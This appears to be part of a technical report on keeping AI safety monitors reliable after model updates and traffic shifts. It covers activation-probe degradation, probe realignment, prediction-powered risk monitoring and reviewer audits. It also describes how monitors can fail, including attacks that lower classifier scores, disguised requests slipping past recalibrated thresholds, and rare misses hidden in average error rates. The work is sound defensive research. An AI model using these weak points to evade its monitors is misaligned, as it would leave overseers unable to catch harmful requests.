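### When the model changes instead of the traffic

A monitor that reads activations can also fail after the model it monitors is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested the same probes after twelve kinds of update. With four monitoring tasks, six layers and five training samples, this gave 2,520 usable combinations.

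Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional parameters, caused a drop that large in about 43% of cases, and using LoRA on an already quantized model did so in 54%. About one probe in seven fell below an AUROC of 0.70 after fine-tuning, while none did after quantization.

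The damage also depended on the task. The table covers all twelve kinds of update.

| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before the update | Share with a drop of 0.05 or more | Median change in detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
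| Unsafe requests versus safe lookalikes | 0.993 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

Two of the fine-tuning updates trained the models to rewrite text without personal information. This may have changed the activations that the personal-information probe reads, although Duan did not test this explanation.

When Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations, the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in 42 test cases. The updated models usually still represented harmful and harmless requests differently, but the direction of that difference had changed, so the old probe classified them less accurately.

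Duan could therefore repair probes without labels. The method runs the same prompts through the old and new models, then fits a map A that approximately converts each prompt's new activations into its old ones. The old probe h then scores the converted activations as h(Aφ′(x)), where φ′(x) is the new model's activations on prompt x. Of 216 combinations tested, 111 needed repair, and the method repaired them all. For personal information, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Mismatching the prompts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on running the same prompts through both models.

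Realignment avoids the circular problem of recalibrating on live traffic. It doesn't treat the prompts as normal, so a few harmful ones shouldn't make the probe accept attacks. However, the company needs access to the old model, and the repaired probe will keep the old probe's mistakes.

The standard for "repaired" was also lenient, since a probe only had to regain half its lost AUROC or end up above 0.70. Duan reports the repairs only in AUROC, so the repaired probes may still have the wrong threshold. Shire and Kim had already found that an update can cause many more false alarms while hardly changing AUROC.

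Fixing the threshold should be easier after a model update than after a change in traffic. If users still ask the same questions, the old trusted requests remain representative, so the company can run them through the updated model and recalibrate on the new scores. A monitor that reads the model's answers needs more work, because the updated model may answer differently and someone would have to check the new answers.

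### A few labels and many predictions

Human labels go further if another model helps. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label many cases and a few human labels to correct its errors. They estimate the error rate of the system they are monitoring as

η × (error rate on the unlabelled cases, according to the second model) + (error rate on the human-labelled cases, according to people) − η × (error rate on the human-labelled cases, according to the second model)

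Suppose a second model labels the assistant's monitor as wrong on 3% of 15,000 random requests. On another 1,000 random requests, people find that the monitor is wrong on 2%, while the second model labels it as wrong on 2.8%. With η = 1, the estimate is 3% + (2% − 2.8%), or 2.2%. The correction in parentheses makes the estimate right on average, however poor the second model is. A better second model makes the estimate less noisy, and the method adjusts η from past data to rely less on a poor one.

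The method raises an alarm when

L(t) > U₀ + ε

where L(t) is a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began, U₀ an upper bound on the error rate before deployment, and ε the increase the developer will tolerate. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, even if the developer checks after every new label. In most of their experiments the limit was 25%.

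The test used a small language model answering questions, with one human-labelled and 15 unlabelled questions at each step. From step 200, the questions became harder. The average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500. With human labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530, so the predictions saved around 30 labels. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alarm came at about step 450.

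The average error rate since monitoring began also rises slowly after a long period with few errors. If a system had a 5% error rate for 1,000 steps and then a 25% error rate, the average would take another 333 steps to pass 10%. Statistical uncertainty would delay the alarm further.

Errors on rare attacks can have little effect on the overall error rate. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that misses every attack adds only 0.1 percentage points to that rate. The company would have to track missed attacks separately, which requires labelled attacks.

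### What each method takes on trust

| Method | What it needs from the new conditions | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating on live traffic | Unlabelled requests | That attacks are much rarer than the false-alarm budget |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Unlabelled requests | That only the mix of requests has changed and the estimated weights are accurate |
| Barber and colleagues' recency weights | Recent checked examples | That traffic has changed little since those examples |
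| Adaptive conformal inference | A verdict on every alarm | The verdicts, and that a long-run average is good enough |
| Realigning a probe | The same prompts run through both models | The old probe's judgements |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | A few random cases with human labels | The human labels, and that the sample is random |

Prediction-powered monitoring has the easiest assumptions for a company to meet, because the company can control how it samples requests and checks the labels, but not whether attackers change only the mix of requests. However, this method only shows that performance has got worse, so the company still has to find a new threshold.

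### Auditing the new traffic

A small audit can often distinguish an attack from a harmless change. In the example where alarms rose from 1% to 3% of traffic, about two-thirds of the alarms came from the attack. Reviewers who read ten random alarms would have about a one in 60,000 chance of seeing no attacks. If students had caused the increase instead, the reviewers would find mostly coursework.

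The company could then set a new threshold using random harmless requests. A 1% budget requires 299 of them for 95% confidence. If the attack makes up 2% of traffic, finding that many takes about 305 checks, which one person could finish in about ten hours at two minutes each. A 0.1% budget would take about 3,000 checks, or 100 hours.

Reviewers can get a more useful threshold for similar effort by checking the highest-scoring requests first, which is the idea behind Bashari and colleagues' Label-Trim. The company takes 10,000 random requests, and reviewers work down from the highest score until they have found 82 harmless ones. If the sample contains 200 attack requests that all score above the 82nd harmless one, this takes 282 checks. Setting the threshold at the 82nd-highest harmless score gives the same 95% confidence but is less cautious, so the monitor catches more attacks. Reviewers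 don't need to find attacks further down the list, because those can't raise the threshold.

Both audits assume that the requests are independent and that traffic has stopped changing, but a sample from the students' first day may not represent their second week. Reviewers would also have to recognise the attack. If its requests look like ordinary coursework, reviewers may label them harmless, and the new threshold will let similar requests through.

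### Abstaining until the audit is done

While reviewers work, the company can keep the old threshold and treat its alarms as uncertain. Leong's conformal layer similarly abstains when its set of possible labels contains both "harmless" and "harmful", or neither. When the layer abstains, the monitored system needs a fallback, such as a slower classifier, a human reviewer or a refusal.

How disruptive false alarms are depends on what each alarm triggers. In the example of the biology students, keeping the old threshold adds 10,000 false alarms a day. This may be acceptable for a few days if an alarm only sends a request to a second classifier, but it is much worse if each alarm blocks a student. Anthropic accepted the greater disruption for biology queries when it launched Claude Fable 5.

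For a short period, keeping the old threshold is usually safer than recalibrating on unchecked traffic. The company can see and correct extra false alarms, but it may not notice attacks that a raised threshold lets through.

Keeping the old threshold doesn't help when a shift lowers the scores of attacks, as the suffixes did with DeBERTa. Alarms then become rarer, and reviewers who read only those learn nothing about the attacks that got through. They would have to sample unflagged requests as well. If one in 1,000 of those were harmful, they would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.
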